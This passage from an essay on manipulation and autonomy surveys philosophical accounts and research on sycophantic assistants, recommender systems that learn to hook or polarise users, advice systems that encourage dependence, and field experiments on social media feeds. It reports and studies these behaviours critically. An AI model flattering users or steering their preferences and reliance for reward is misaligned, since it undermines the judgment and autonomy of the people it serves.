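Klenk's account requires less of the machine because, in his later version, a function can take the place of an aim. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024) gives the example of YouTube's recommender system. Its influence on viewers is not accidental because the system optimises for engagement, whether or not anyone intended a particular effect. The system does not check whether a video gives the viewer a reason to watch it. A system that only maximises viewing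 time can therefore manipulate people without having any aims of its own. The account also gives the right answer about Daniel, because producing that desire in him was not the function of anything the other person did.

This account, too, risks covering too much. Klenk suggested in 2021 that machines might be unable in principle to influence people without manipulating them, because most could not understand causes, let alone reasons. That obstacle looks smaller now that companies use automatic checks in training. When an answer scores well because its proof is correct, it scores well because of the reasons it contains. A broad definition may also be less of a problem when applied to AI than to people. Tarsney argues in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards than people ordinarily apply to each other.

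### An assistant that praises a plan

Suppose the woman has resigned and shows her assistant a plan to live on freelance work, and it replies that the plan is brave and well thought out. Nobody at the company that built the assistant asked for flattery, but praise earned good ratings in training.

On the hidden-influence account, her weakness is that she likes encouragement, and the influence is hidden because she can't see the ratings that led to the praise. But the account also requires someone to intend the influence. The company may be manipulating her if its engineers noticed the flattery and kept it because flattered users come back, but if nobody noticed it, no one is manipulating her. If she has read that chatbots flatter people, the influence may no longer be hidden, although the praise might still work on her.

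On the faulty-mental-state account, it matters whether the plan is good. If she has two clients and needs ten, the praise gives her a false belief and more confidence than her situation justifies. If the plan is sound, the same praise doesn't produce a faulty mental state. On Noggle's own version, praising a bad plan still isn't manipulation, because the assistant isn't trying to produce a state that it regards as faulty.

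On Klenk's account, whether the assistant is manipulating her depends on why it praised the plan. She could test this by deleting the clients from the plan and submitting it again, otherwise unchanged, in a new conversation. If the assistant still praises it, the plan's merits probably didn't produce the praise, and the assistant is manipulating her even if the original plan was good. If it now warns her that she has no income, its training has made it respond to reasons, at least on this point, and it doesn't matter that its answers also earn good ratings. A real assistant could easily do some of each, for example by mentioning the missing clients while still praising the plan.

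Her own reaction may add to the problem. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people trusted flattering models more, and warned that users' positive feedback can lead models to flatter more.

### Process harm and outcome harm

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm comes from the attempt to bypass or weaken someone's reasoning, and it occurs even if the attempt fails. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt changes what the person believes or does, and the change is bad for them. Manipulative praise from the assistant causes only process harm if the woman ignores it, or if she follows a good plan and prospers. If she follows a bad plan and uses up her savings, it causes outcome harm as well.

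The researchers estimate process harm by counting manipulative tactics in a model's messages. To estimate outcome harm, they compare changes in belief and behaviour among people who talked to the model with changes among people who only read information cards. They call the result "persuasive efficacy", because honest arguments may have caused some of the change. The model had a covert goal in both test conditions, even when nobody told it to use manipulative tactics, so the counts are a poor guide to an assistant like the woman's, which has no secret instructions. Their definition of manipulation also requires a deliberate attempt to undermine reasoning, so it may not cover praise that nobody planned.

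Susser and colleagues believe that manipulation harms a person's decision-making even when it is well meant. A person manipulated into eating better for his own good becomes healthier but no longer understands why he acts as he does. They quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose his own furniture even though a decorator might choose better.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sophie Gibert argues that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong only because it infringes some other right. If she is correct, pointing to process harm can't establish that AI influence is a distinct kind of risk. Critics of the assistant would have to name the right that its praise infringed. The difficulty for Gibert's view is finding such a right in every clear case of wrongful manipulation.

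### From manipulation to lost autonomy

Susser and colleagues trace all the harms of manipulation to a loss of autonomy, because manipulation can lead people to pursue ends they haven't chosen or to act for reasons that aren't their own. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, object that being manipulated doesn't automatically mean losing autonomy. On their reading, Susser and colleagues treat lost autonomy as part of what manipulation means, just as being unmarried is part of what "bachelor" means. Klenk and Hancock argue that the connection is at most like the one between bottles and plastic, since many bottles are plastic but a bottle doesn't have to be.

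Their counterexample is Cordula, who uses an app called Breakthrough to free herself from social expectations. The app reminds her of her goals, points out how convention may have shaped them, and gives her chances to reconsider. She stops seeing several old friends, trains for a triathlon, and approves of the change. Klenk and Hancock consider her autonomous because she responds to reasons and endorses her motives, but they also think the app seems to manipulate her because it has gained an overpowering influence over her life.

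They also argue, more generally, that we can always ask how a person came to endorse her motives, then how she came to accept her grounds for endorsing them, and so on. Manipulation could enter at any stage, so a theory that required every stage to be free of it would set the bar for autonomy much too high.

Cordula is not a very convincing example. The app openly does what she installed it to do, so it doesn't seem to manipulate her on the hidden-influence account. It also works largely by showing her reasons, so it may not manipulate her on Klenk's account either. Anyone who still thinks it has too much power over her might equally doubt that she is autonomous.

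The general argument is stronger, but Christman's conditions are a possible answer to it, because they rule out only influences that the person would have resisted or that inhibited her reflection. Someone could therefore remain autonomous after manipulation she would not have minded, which partly supports Klenk and Hancock.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sarah Buss argues that people still make their own choices when someone manipulates them, and that an autonomous person wouldn't reject all manipulation, since falling in love often involves much of it. One reply is that a person with false beliefs may keep her values and her ability to reason but lose the ability to achieve what she has chosen, and that this second ability is plausibly part of autonomy. Another is that manipulation can reduce autonomy briefly but protect it in the long run. If Tonya has decided to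 leave an abusive partner and Irving manipulates her into not going back, he interferes with one choice to preserve a more important one.

Susser and colleagues could also make the weaker claim that manipulation usually reduces autonomy. That is easier to believe, but it needs evidence. Klenk and Hancock want researchers to study the experiences that make people feel that technology has compromised their autonomy. Such studies would help, but they would mainly measure perceived autonomy.

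How much evidence is needed to show that manipulation has reduced someone's autonomy depends on the definition of manipulation. If it means exploiting someone's weaknesses without her knowledge, then a manipulated person has probably lost some autonomy. Klenk's definition is the easiest to apply to software, but it also covers the politician whose sound arguments may leave voters better able to decide for themselves. Evidence that an assistant manipulates people in Klenk's sense is therefore weak evidence that they have lost control of their decisions. In the woman's case, one would still have to find out whether the praise stopped her from checking her plan.

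## How can a recommender system learn to change its users?

A recommender system can learn to influence its users without any theory of psychology, as long as it has a record of what people clicked and an objective that includes their future clicks.

### A user who can change

Engineers often describe recommendation as a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made in sequence. At each step the system is in some state and takes an action, which earns a reward and may alter the state. In a video feed, the action is the next item, the reward is a click or viewing time, and the state is whatever the system has recorded about the user. To study influence, researchers add the user's actual interests to the state. The system can't observe these directly, but the items it shows can change them.

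The usual objective is the expected value of r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ, where r₁ is the reward from the next item and n, the horizon, is the number of items the system plans for. If n is 1, the system shows whatever the user is most likely to click now. If n is larger, it can also favour an item for its effect on later clicks. A click adds the same amount to the sum whether the system got it by learning what the user likes or by changing what the user likes.

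In an invented example, a feed has two kinds of item, varied and outrage. A "varied" user clicks varied items with probability 0.5 and outrage items with probability 0.4. Each outrage item has a 0.2 chance of turning her into a "hooked" user, who clicks outrage items with probability 0.9 and never changes back. The table gives the expected total clicks under two simple policies.

| Items shown | Clicks if always varied | Clicks if always outrage | Chance she is hooked by then, if always outrage |
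|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 20% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 36% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.48 | 49% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.12 | 59% |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.8 | 89% |
| 20 | 10.0 | 15.5 | 99% |

The chance that she is still varied when item t arrives is 0.8^(t−1), so the expected clicks on that item are 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.8^(t−1). Outrage is behind for the first three items and takes the lead at the fourth.

A one-step ranker compares 0.5 expected clicks with 0.4 and shows her a varied item, and it keeps doing so as long as she stays varied. A system that plans ahead also counts later clicks. Showing an outrage item loses a tenth of a click now, but brings a 0.2 chance of 0.4 extra clicks on every later item. The expected gain exceeds the loss when at least two more items are still to come.

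A recommender system can learn to hook users without anyone programming the concept of a hooked user into it. A reinforcement-learning algorithm tries different items, keeps a running estimate of the total reward that follows each choice, and increasingly makes the choices with the highest estimates. People who are shown outrageous content early click more later, so the algorithm raises its estimate for showing it early.

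### Programs that found the shortcut

Other parts of the training process can undo the short-sightedness that makes a one-step ranker look safe. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied when a recommender learns to raise its accuracy by making its users more predictable. They called an incentive "hidden" if a learning algorithm behaves as though it were absent, and looked for changes in training that would lead the algorithm to act on it.

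One of their tests was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current score by half a point and raises its next score by a full point. A program that learns only from its current score should never cooperate, and the ordinary learning algorithm almost never did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Large populations often learned to cooperate. Each learner still optimised one step at a time, but selection favoured learners whose earlier moves had raised their later scores.

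Krueger and colleagues saw a similar effect in a toy news recommender. In this environment, showing users an article on a topic raised their interest in it, and users who disliked the top article came back less often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but also made it shift users' interests faster and further. They tried rotating the learners among separate copies of the environment, so that no learner could benefit from changes it had caused. This largely worked in the simple tests but failed in the news recommender.

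The drift in users' interests was part of the environment's design, so the experiment can't show that real users' interests drift. But it does show that selection can make a short-sighted system act as if it planned ahead. A company may do something similar if it trains several one-step rankers and keeps the one that produces the most viewing in a month-long trial.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied systems that do plan. "User tampering" is their term for a recommender's changing a user's opinions or preferences as a way to get more engagement later. They distinguish two conditions:

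- Tampering is *learnable* if the system can change the user's interests and some such change would increase its expected reward.
- A system *exploits* tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it in a world where recommendations had no effect on interests.

In their simulation, a system made 30 recommendations to each user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking each of the other two kinds. The researchers assumed that articles from the opposing side make partisans more partisan, and they cite studies of social media to support this.

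For left-wing users, the system learned a three-phase strategy. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what the user would click. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, which these users seldom clicked but which pushed them further left. After that it showed mostly left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. For right-wing users, it learned the same strategy with left and right swapped. Centrists, whom the system could not polarise, got recommendations close to their original tastes.

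The manipulative strategy earned surprisingly little. A crude rule that recommended at random for the first third of the session, then stayed with whichever source had done best, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans found this worrying because training kept producing the manipulative strategy even though a mostly harmless one did about as well. But the result also suggests that a company could stop tampering with little loss of reward, if real users resemble the simulated ones.

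One possible remedy is to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a fixed model of the user's original interests, rather than for her actual clicks. Changing her interests would then not increase the system's reward. But if she became interested in politics on her own, the system would still make recommendations based on her old interests.

### Forecasting and penalising the change

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed that companies forecast how a recommender would change users' preferences before releasing it. Their method trains a model on records of what users saw and chose, then uses it to simulate how those users' preferences would develop under the new system. It compares the result with two scenarios the researchers considered comparatively safe: one in which users keep their initial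 preferences, and one in which their preferences develop as they would if the feed showed items at random.

The researchers tested the method on simulated users because nobody can directly observe a real person's true preferences. They had users with certain preferences choose more predictably, which made those preferences more profitable. The table shows the value of each system's recommendations by three standards.

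| System | By users' current preferences (engagement) | By their starting preferences | By the preferences a random feed would have produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step ranker | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning system | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Planning system with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The planning system got the most engagement, from items that had no value by its users' original preferences. The penalty reversed this, but engagement fell by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe that loss as slight, though it put the penalised system below even the plain one-step ranker. A company that depends on engagement would be unlikely to accept it voluntarily. The penalised system's high scores in the last two columns are also less impressive than they look, because it was trained partly to maximise them.

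The forecasts are better evidence for the method. When the researchers trained a planning system on the learned model of users without the penalty, the model estimated the system's combined score at 7.17, but the true score was 3.36. For the penalised system, the estimate was 15.15 and the true score was 15.52. The model greatly overestimated the worse system's score but still ranked the two correctly.

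A random feed is a questionable model of "natural" development. Its contents depend on what people upload, and a random sample from a catalogue full of outrage could hook people too.

### Which version of the user should count?

Both of those baselines treat an earlier or undisturbed self as the one to protect. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask whether any such choice can be right in general. An ordinary Markov decision process has a single reward function, which fixes how much each action and its result are worth. Their dynamic reward Markov decision process has a family of reward functions R_θ, where θ stands for everything about the user that affects her evaluations, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. θ changes over time, and the system's actions can change it, so the same action may be worth different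 amounts to the same person on different days.

Their main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The first exposure is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a believer, and each later exposure is worth +100. The original Bob would want the system never to show him this material, even if he became a believer, but the believer would always want to see it, so no policy is best by both standards. If the system adds up Bob's reactions as they occur, three exposures total +100, so converting him scores higher than leaving him alone.

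The paper compares eight objectives and finds a fault in each:

| Whose evaluation counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | Changing her pays if the changed user is easier to please |
| The user's at the end | Any change pays if she approves of it afterwards |
| The user's at the start | Her old preferences are locked in, and she may still be worse off by her later ones |
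| The user's as she would have become without the system | It gives up on helping her do better than that, and can still influence her badly |
| The user's at each moment, provided the system leaves her development unchanged | Often only doing nothing qualifies |
| The user's immediate reaction, ignoring the future | Clickbait can still win, and the system is less capable |
| One version of the user that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose it, and serving it can still mean changing her into someone else |
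| Every version she could become, none of which may be worse off than without the system | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Serving the starting self has the least obvious fault. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. A system that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there after he comes to hate the life, to satisfy a wish he no longer has. The invented feed has a similar problem if a user is already hooked on outrage when the system first learns her preferences. Serving her starting self then means keeping her hooked, even if she later tires of it.

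These counterexamples don't prove that every possible objective fails, but there is a general reason to expect problems. If two versions of a person disagree about a change, an objective that favors one overrides the other, and an objective that requires both to agree may leave the system with nothing it can do. More data about the user wouldn't help, since the paper already assumes that the system knows exactly what each version wants. Pettigrew's reluctant father, who came to approve of the methods that changed him, is a non-mathematical example of the same problem.

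The formalism also can't distinguish good influence from bad. According to the paper, a different story about the same numbers can make the influence look desirable. If the invented feed offered opera instead of outrage, the same arithmetic would describe someone acquiring a taste she might be grateful for. The model can show that a system would gain by changing a person, but whether the change wrongs her depends on things outside the model, such as whether she would have resisted it.

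Shortening the horizon helps only with some kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues studied a simple class of cases in which a user has one of two sets of preferences and a change between them can't be undone. They proved that a system that maximizes the sum of the user's reactions as they occur will change the user if the changed user brings a higher average reward and the horizon is long enough. A shorter horizon can remove that incentive, but it also leaves out delayed harms. Clickbait gets a click today but erodes the user's trust, so a one-step system shows it, while one with a longer horizon may not. Avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

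Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment* that the most cautious of the eight objectives, which protects every version of the user, would usually recommend inaction. They think influence on preferences is unavoidable and often fine, so they would let systems influence people within limits. One caps how much conflict a system may create between a person's short-term wants and her deeper commitments, and another caps how dissatisfied she may be when she looks back.

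The first limit might protect someone who is hooked on outrage and wishes she weren't. The second has the same weakness as serving the final self, because she looks back with whatever preferences the system has given her. Both limits require somebody to decide how much conflict or regret is too much. They also require measuring preferences that Kanwal and Tran say are partly constructed by the measurement.

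### Users who push back

In most of these models the user just reacts. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies users who try to train the algorithm. In its model, a user deliberately chooses whether to start on an item, but how long she stays depends on impulse. For example, someone might want calm music for work but also love a singer whose songs distract her. If she always accepts the singer's songs, a system that maximises listening time will keep playing them.

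She can change its recommendations by refusing the tempting songs, but she has to refuse often. If they hold her three times as long as the calm ones, she must turn them down more than two times in three. Each time, she gives up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later. Shirali proves that each type of user has a critical horizon. Users who plan further ahead than this can steer the algorithm towards their own interests, and the others end up serving its objective. Even a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click on an otherwise useless button, makes the necessary horizon much shorter.

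The influence is two-way, since the same user may steer the system or be steered by it, depending on how far ahead she plans. This doesn't require her preferences to change, and they stay fixed throughout a session. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) covers users who worry that their opinions will drift and sometimes ignore recommendations on purpose to prevent it.

A person's reliance on a system can change even if her preferences don't. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models a system that can only give advice. The fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the advice is ε, and after each round it becomes (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε), where δ is the rate at which reliance fades and η is how strongly the latest message encourages it. If the system's reward is the person's approval in each round, encouraging reliance gives up some reward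 now for more later, so it is worthwhile only when enough rounds remain. In one worked example, the best strategy never encourages reliance in sessions of 15 rounds but does in sessions of 16. A safety test that used only short sessions would therefore miss the problem. The same incentive can arise in chatbots.

Oberman gives the example of a driver who stops checking the directions she gets and after a year can't find the route alone. Her goals haven't changed, so she has lost competence but not authenticity. A system whose memory is reset often enough has no incentive to encourage this loss, although resetting it doesn't restore competence already lost.

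### From simulated users to real feeds

Clicks may also rise because the user has discovered a taste she already had. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models a consumer who learns her own preferences through experience, while a provider decides what she gets to try. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) similarly attribute a lasting rise in use on a real video platform to the recommender learning about existing demand. In the invented feed, a "hooked" user might have liked outrage all along and needed a few examples to find out, and her clicks could look the same as if the feed had changed her. Discovery can still raise a question about autonomy, because the provider controls which of her tastes she discovers, but this is a much weaker complaint than saying the system gave her a new taste.

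The simulations can't settle which explanation is right, because their designers decided in advance how users would respond. According to *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026), simulating the whole loop between user and system is the main way to study long-term effects when live experiments aren't feasible. Researchers now often use language models to play the users, so they don't have to write a rule for every reaction. But *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) acknowledges that researchers don't yet know how closely such simulations reflect human behaviour. For example, its own simulated users view every recommended post and don't remember any of them.

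Deployed systems also tend to plan less far ahead than the worrying models do. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that a YouTube recommender counted rewards over 4 to 10 hours, and that its components changed watch time by less than 1% in live tests. But companies want longer horizons. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes how Pinterest used signals from people's later activity as a substitute for long-term retention, which is hard to optimise directly. This increased engagement and retention in live tests. Neither result shows that the system changed what anyone wanted, since better recommendations would have the same effect.

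A system that plans a few hours ahead benefits from tampering only if people change quickly enough. In the invented feed, each outrage item hooks one varied user in five, so the system needs to plan only three items ahead. If each item hooked one in a thousand, showing outrage would benefit the system only if more than 250 items remained. Someone watching half-minute videos gets through that many in about two hours. If tastes take months of viewing to change, a system that plans ten hours ahead gains almost nothing by planning to change them, though it could still do so by accident.

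## Do engagement-driven feeds take away control over one's own attention?

A system that plans only a few hours ahead may gain little by changing a user's tastes, but it can affect what that user thinks about tonight. This matters for autonomy because people can weigh only the reasons that occur to them. The woman who disliked her job might have compared her savings with her rent, or phoned a friend who had resigned and regretted it. If she spent the evening on resignation stories, she may have done neither. Frankfurt's test concerns whether she endorses a desire, and Christman's concerns whether she would have resisted the way it developed. Attention matters earlier because it affects which desires and options she examines.

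Critics of feeds have to explain what is wrong with the way feeds redirect attention, since a fire alarm or a sister with news redirects it too.

### The case against the attention economy

The "attention economy" is the business of attracting people's attention and selling it to advertisers. The longer users stay, the more attention a company has to sell. In *Stand out of our Light* (2018), James Williams describes three kinds of damage, each named after a light that technology can block. The "spotlight" is a person's control over what she thinks and does in the moment, which a notification can disrupt. The "starlight" is her ability to pursue her goals and values over time, and the "daylight" is the basic capacities she needs to run her life. He believes technology puts the human will at risk as well as attention.

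According to Stanford Ethics in Society's *Manuscript Workshop with James Williams* (2018), Williams argues that digital technologies favour people's impulses over their intentions. He also argues that giving attention to one thing means giving up alternatives, including "all the yous you could have been" (quoted in IAPP's *Book review*). But that is also true of spending an evening with a novel. His claim about impulses is more specific, and supporting it requires evidence about what people intended to do.

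In *Ethics of the Attention Economy*, Bhargava and Velasquez argue more narrowly that social media companies commonly design their platforms in ways that make them addictive, and that this harms users in an unjustified, demeaning and exploitative way. They say the platforms' benefits don't justify the harm because people could have those benefits without the addiction.

Bhargava and Velasquez also think social media addiction raises concerns that addiction to alcohol or cigarettes does not. One is that users help make the product harder to stop using. A platform's engineers can show two versions of a feature to different groups of users and keep whichever holds people longer, whereas a cigarette doesn't adapt to its smoker. But this argument covers only people who are addicted to the product, not someone who enjoys an hour a day and could easily stop.

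*Attention is all they need* (González de la Torre, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran, 2024) bases a broader argument on habit. It favours the view that people can take in more information than they need for the task at hand, and that attention keeps their actions coherent. Psychologists have often instead treated attention as a bottleneck that lets through only as much information as the brain can handle. On the paper's account, a platform captures attention by getting people to start a different activity and making it a habit.

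Designers begin with a trigger, such as a notification light, and make the response nearly effortless. They then reward it unpredictably, because a behaviour rewarded only sometimes lasts longer than one rewarded every time. A dull video may come just before a very funny one. Eventually boredom or anxiety becomes the trigger, and the phone no longer has to light up. Someone stuck in front of a blank document opens TikTok, and each time she does, the habit gets stronger.

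González de la Torre and colleagues regard a person as a network of habits and call a habit bad if it endangers the whole network. This explains how someone can pick up her phone voluntarily every time and still be losing control. But it gives odd results as a test of lost autonomy. A new baby disrupts most of its parents' habits, but that alone doesn't mean they have stopped governing themselves. And if a woman's sleep, meals and friendships have all adjusted to her feed, her network of habits may be stable even if she has lost control of her attention. Christman made a similar objection to theories that rely on coherence, since a manipulator could arrange a coherent life.

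### Nobody makes them watch

In American Compass' *Attention economy author discussion*, one speaker points out that social media companies want people to stay with what they have made, just as writers try to lure people into reading the next sentence. Users can close the app, and they decide which accounts to follow. Their choices also contribute to some apparent effects of recommendations. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) notes research finding that viewers often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions or links from other sites, although many people had suspected YouTube's recommendations of leading them there.

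A feed can take up someone's time, override her wishes, or change her views, and each of these can happen without the others. A good novel can take up a weekend that the reader would gladly spend the same way again. A documentary can change someone's mind in an hour by presenting good evidence. So the objection is right that the hours people spend on a feed don't show that it overrides their wishes. But the objection would be hard to defend if people wanted, in advance, to watch less than they end up watching, and would give something up to do so.

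### Paying to be stopped

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, tested this with an experiment. Economists define addiction by two features: habit formation, meaning that using something today increases use later, and self-control problems, meaning that people intend to use less and then don't. (The main American manual of psychiatric diagnosis recognises gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction, but not social media addiction.)

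*Digital addiction* (2026), a policy brief with the same title, reports that the three economists recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020. An app on the participants' phones recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, some participants earned $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they were still using these apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group. About a fifth of the reduction had therefore lasted, which is evidence of habit formation.

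Other participants received a feature that let them set a daily time limit for each app, starting the next day. Although they weren't paid to use it, 89% did. Their use of the apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks, and they were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for another three weeks. The feature would be worth nothing to people who already used the apps exactly as much as they wanted.

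The economists fitted a model of people's choices to these results and estimated that self-control problems caused 31% of use, or an average of 48 minutes a day. That is nearly double the reduction that the limits produced, so the exact figure depends on the model. The estimate also gives the free-choice objection considerable support, because it implies that people would still have kept more than two-thirds of their use without self-control problems. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

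Participants weren't representative of American adults, and adjusting for this raised the estimate. But the researchers helped them set limits that matched their own ideal use, which probably made the limits more effective. The experiment also took place before short-video feeds were as widespread as they are now.

The bigger problem with blaming the ranking is that the experiment measured whole apps and even web browsers, so it can't show how much of the 48 minutes came from a feed that selects items for engagement and how much came from friends' photos or simply having a phone within reach. Allcott and colleagues call a feature addictive if users, choosing in advance, would prefer not to have it, and merely engaging if it makes people want to spend more time. Both kinds increase viewing time, and the economists want more research to tell them apart. Meanwhile, in March 2026, jurors in Los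 Angeles decided that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently.

There is some reason to side with a person's decision to limit her scrolling over her desire for another video. The limits kept reducing use for months, so they probably didn't express a passing mood. The same person also sets a limit one day and wants to scroll past it the next, whereas in the previous section's examples a later self had replaced an earlier one, and choosing between them looked hopeless. She resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict, although for most people the struggle is much milder.

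She loses self-control, which is part of her competence, but her values may be unaffected. She may not be much unhappier either. The payments improved participants' overall well-being by 0.09 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), and researchers usually regard effects of about 0.2 as small. The improvement came mainly from better concentration, and there was no significant effect on happiness, depression or anxiety.

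### What users want to see

Time limits indicate how much people want to watch, but not whether they want what the feed shows them. Milli and colleagues studied this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking chose and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then saw these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

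Users rated tweets in the ranked feed 0.06 SD higher overall than those in the chronological feed, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 SD lower. Those political tweets also expressed much more anger (0.75 SD) and made readers angrier (0.37 SD). Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking increased time spent on the site. So the ranking held people's attention while giving them little more of what they said they wanted overall, and less of what they wanted in political tweets.

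People sometimes answer surveys to look good, so a defender of the ranking could argue that clicks better reveal what they want. But Allcott's participants gave up money for their limits, which is harder to explain as a wish to look good. Neither clicks nor survey answers obviously show the user's real preference. For autonomy, the survey answer has the advantage that the user considered the tweet before giving it, whereas she may linger on a tweet because it annoys her.

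A feed that followed people's stated wishes wouldn't necessarily make them more open-minded. Milli and colleagues built a third list from the ten tweets that each user most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because it left out tweets from the user's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, so a platform with more tweets might find civil ones from opponents that users did want to see.

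The chronological list was also an imperfect record of free choice, because Twitter's earlier recommendations may have led users to follow some of the accounts in it.

### Do feeds change political opinions?

During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta on large experiments on Facebook and Instagram. In one, they replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. This changed how much political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes over up to three months. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists three related experiments that also found no effect on political attitudes. One reduced posts from like-minded sources, another removed reshared posts, and the third removed political advertisements.

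*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation for results like these, which seemed to show that ranking has little political influence. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. 4,965 people finished.

Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement by 0.14 SD and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. For example, people who switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The switch didn't affect which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties. People who switched from the algorithmic to the chronological feed showed no significant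 change in their political attitudes.

The algorithm promoted posts by political activists and conservatives, and new users of it began to follow conservative activists. Users who stopped using it kept following the same accounts. If recommendations affect opinion largely by changing whom people follow, turning them off later would have little effect, which may be why the Meta experiment found no effect.

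This complicates the claim that people choose their own sources. A user may follow an activist because the algorithm showed her his posts, and after that his posts reach her because she follows him. If she later checks whether she chose to follow him, she will find that she did. Her choice could still be her own by Christman's test, if she wouldn't have minded learning how she came across him. The experiment doesn't show that X's software learned to make people conservative. It could have had that effect by accident, by promoting accounts that get a strong response.

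Only about 1,200 of the participants started on the chronological feed, and they had chosen it over the default. They may respond differently from other users, for example because they have a stronger desire for control, so the difference between the effects of turning the algorithm on and turning it off could partly reflect who they were. The change in opinion also seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and Independents, and the study covered only one platform in one year.

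Gauthier and colleagues compared two whole feeds, which differ in many ways. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, changed one kind of content. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Americans installed a browser extension that ran on their X feeds for ten days, with the first three as a baseline. A language model identified posts that expressed strong hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. For some people the extension moved these posts down the feed, and for others it added more of them.

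Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer of these posts made them 2.1 points warmer, and seeing more made them 2.5 points cooler, compared with people whose feeds the researchers left alone. The true effects could be close to zero or about twice as large. People who saw fewer such posts also felt less angry and sad while scrolling, but this didn't show up in a survey after the experiment. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on the time people spent on X or how often they liked and shared posts.

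Most participants (74%) noticed no effect on their experience of X. They had agreed to take part in a study, but ordinary users would be unlikely to notice if the platform made a similar change. That would make the influence hidden in Susser and colleagues' sense, though not necessarily manipulative.

Stray and colleagues ran the largest and longest independent trial so far. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension altered what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. A control group kept the platforms' own rankings, and everyone else got one of five alternatives meant to improve relations between political groups. One promoted compassionate and well-reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from reliable sources across the political spectrum.

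On average, the alternatives reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.03 SD. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points out of 100. Stray and colleagues compare this with an average rise of 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of that rise. This comparison makes a small change sound large. However, the effect might be bigger if a platform made the same change for everyone, partly because the extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones, and partly because people would start to write different posts.

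The effects on time spent were also small and varied between platforms. People spent about 0.4 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.3 minutes more on X. A less divisive ranking therefore doesn't always reduce viewing time.

However, users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms with the new rankings, by 0.04 SD on average. The decline was largest for the ranking that added news and for one that showed posts contradicting political stereotypes. The news ranking was also one of the two that most clearly reduced hostility. A platform that adopted it without asking users would be giving them a feed they liked slightly less in order to change how they felt about their opponents. Many would approve of the aim, but users could still object that nobody had consulted them.

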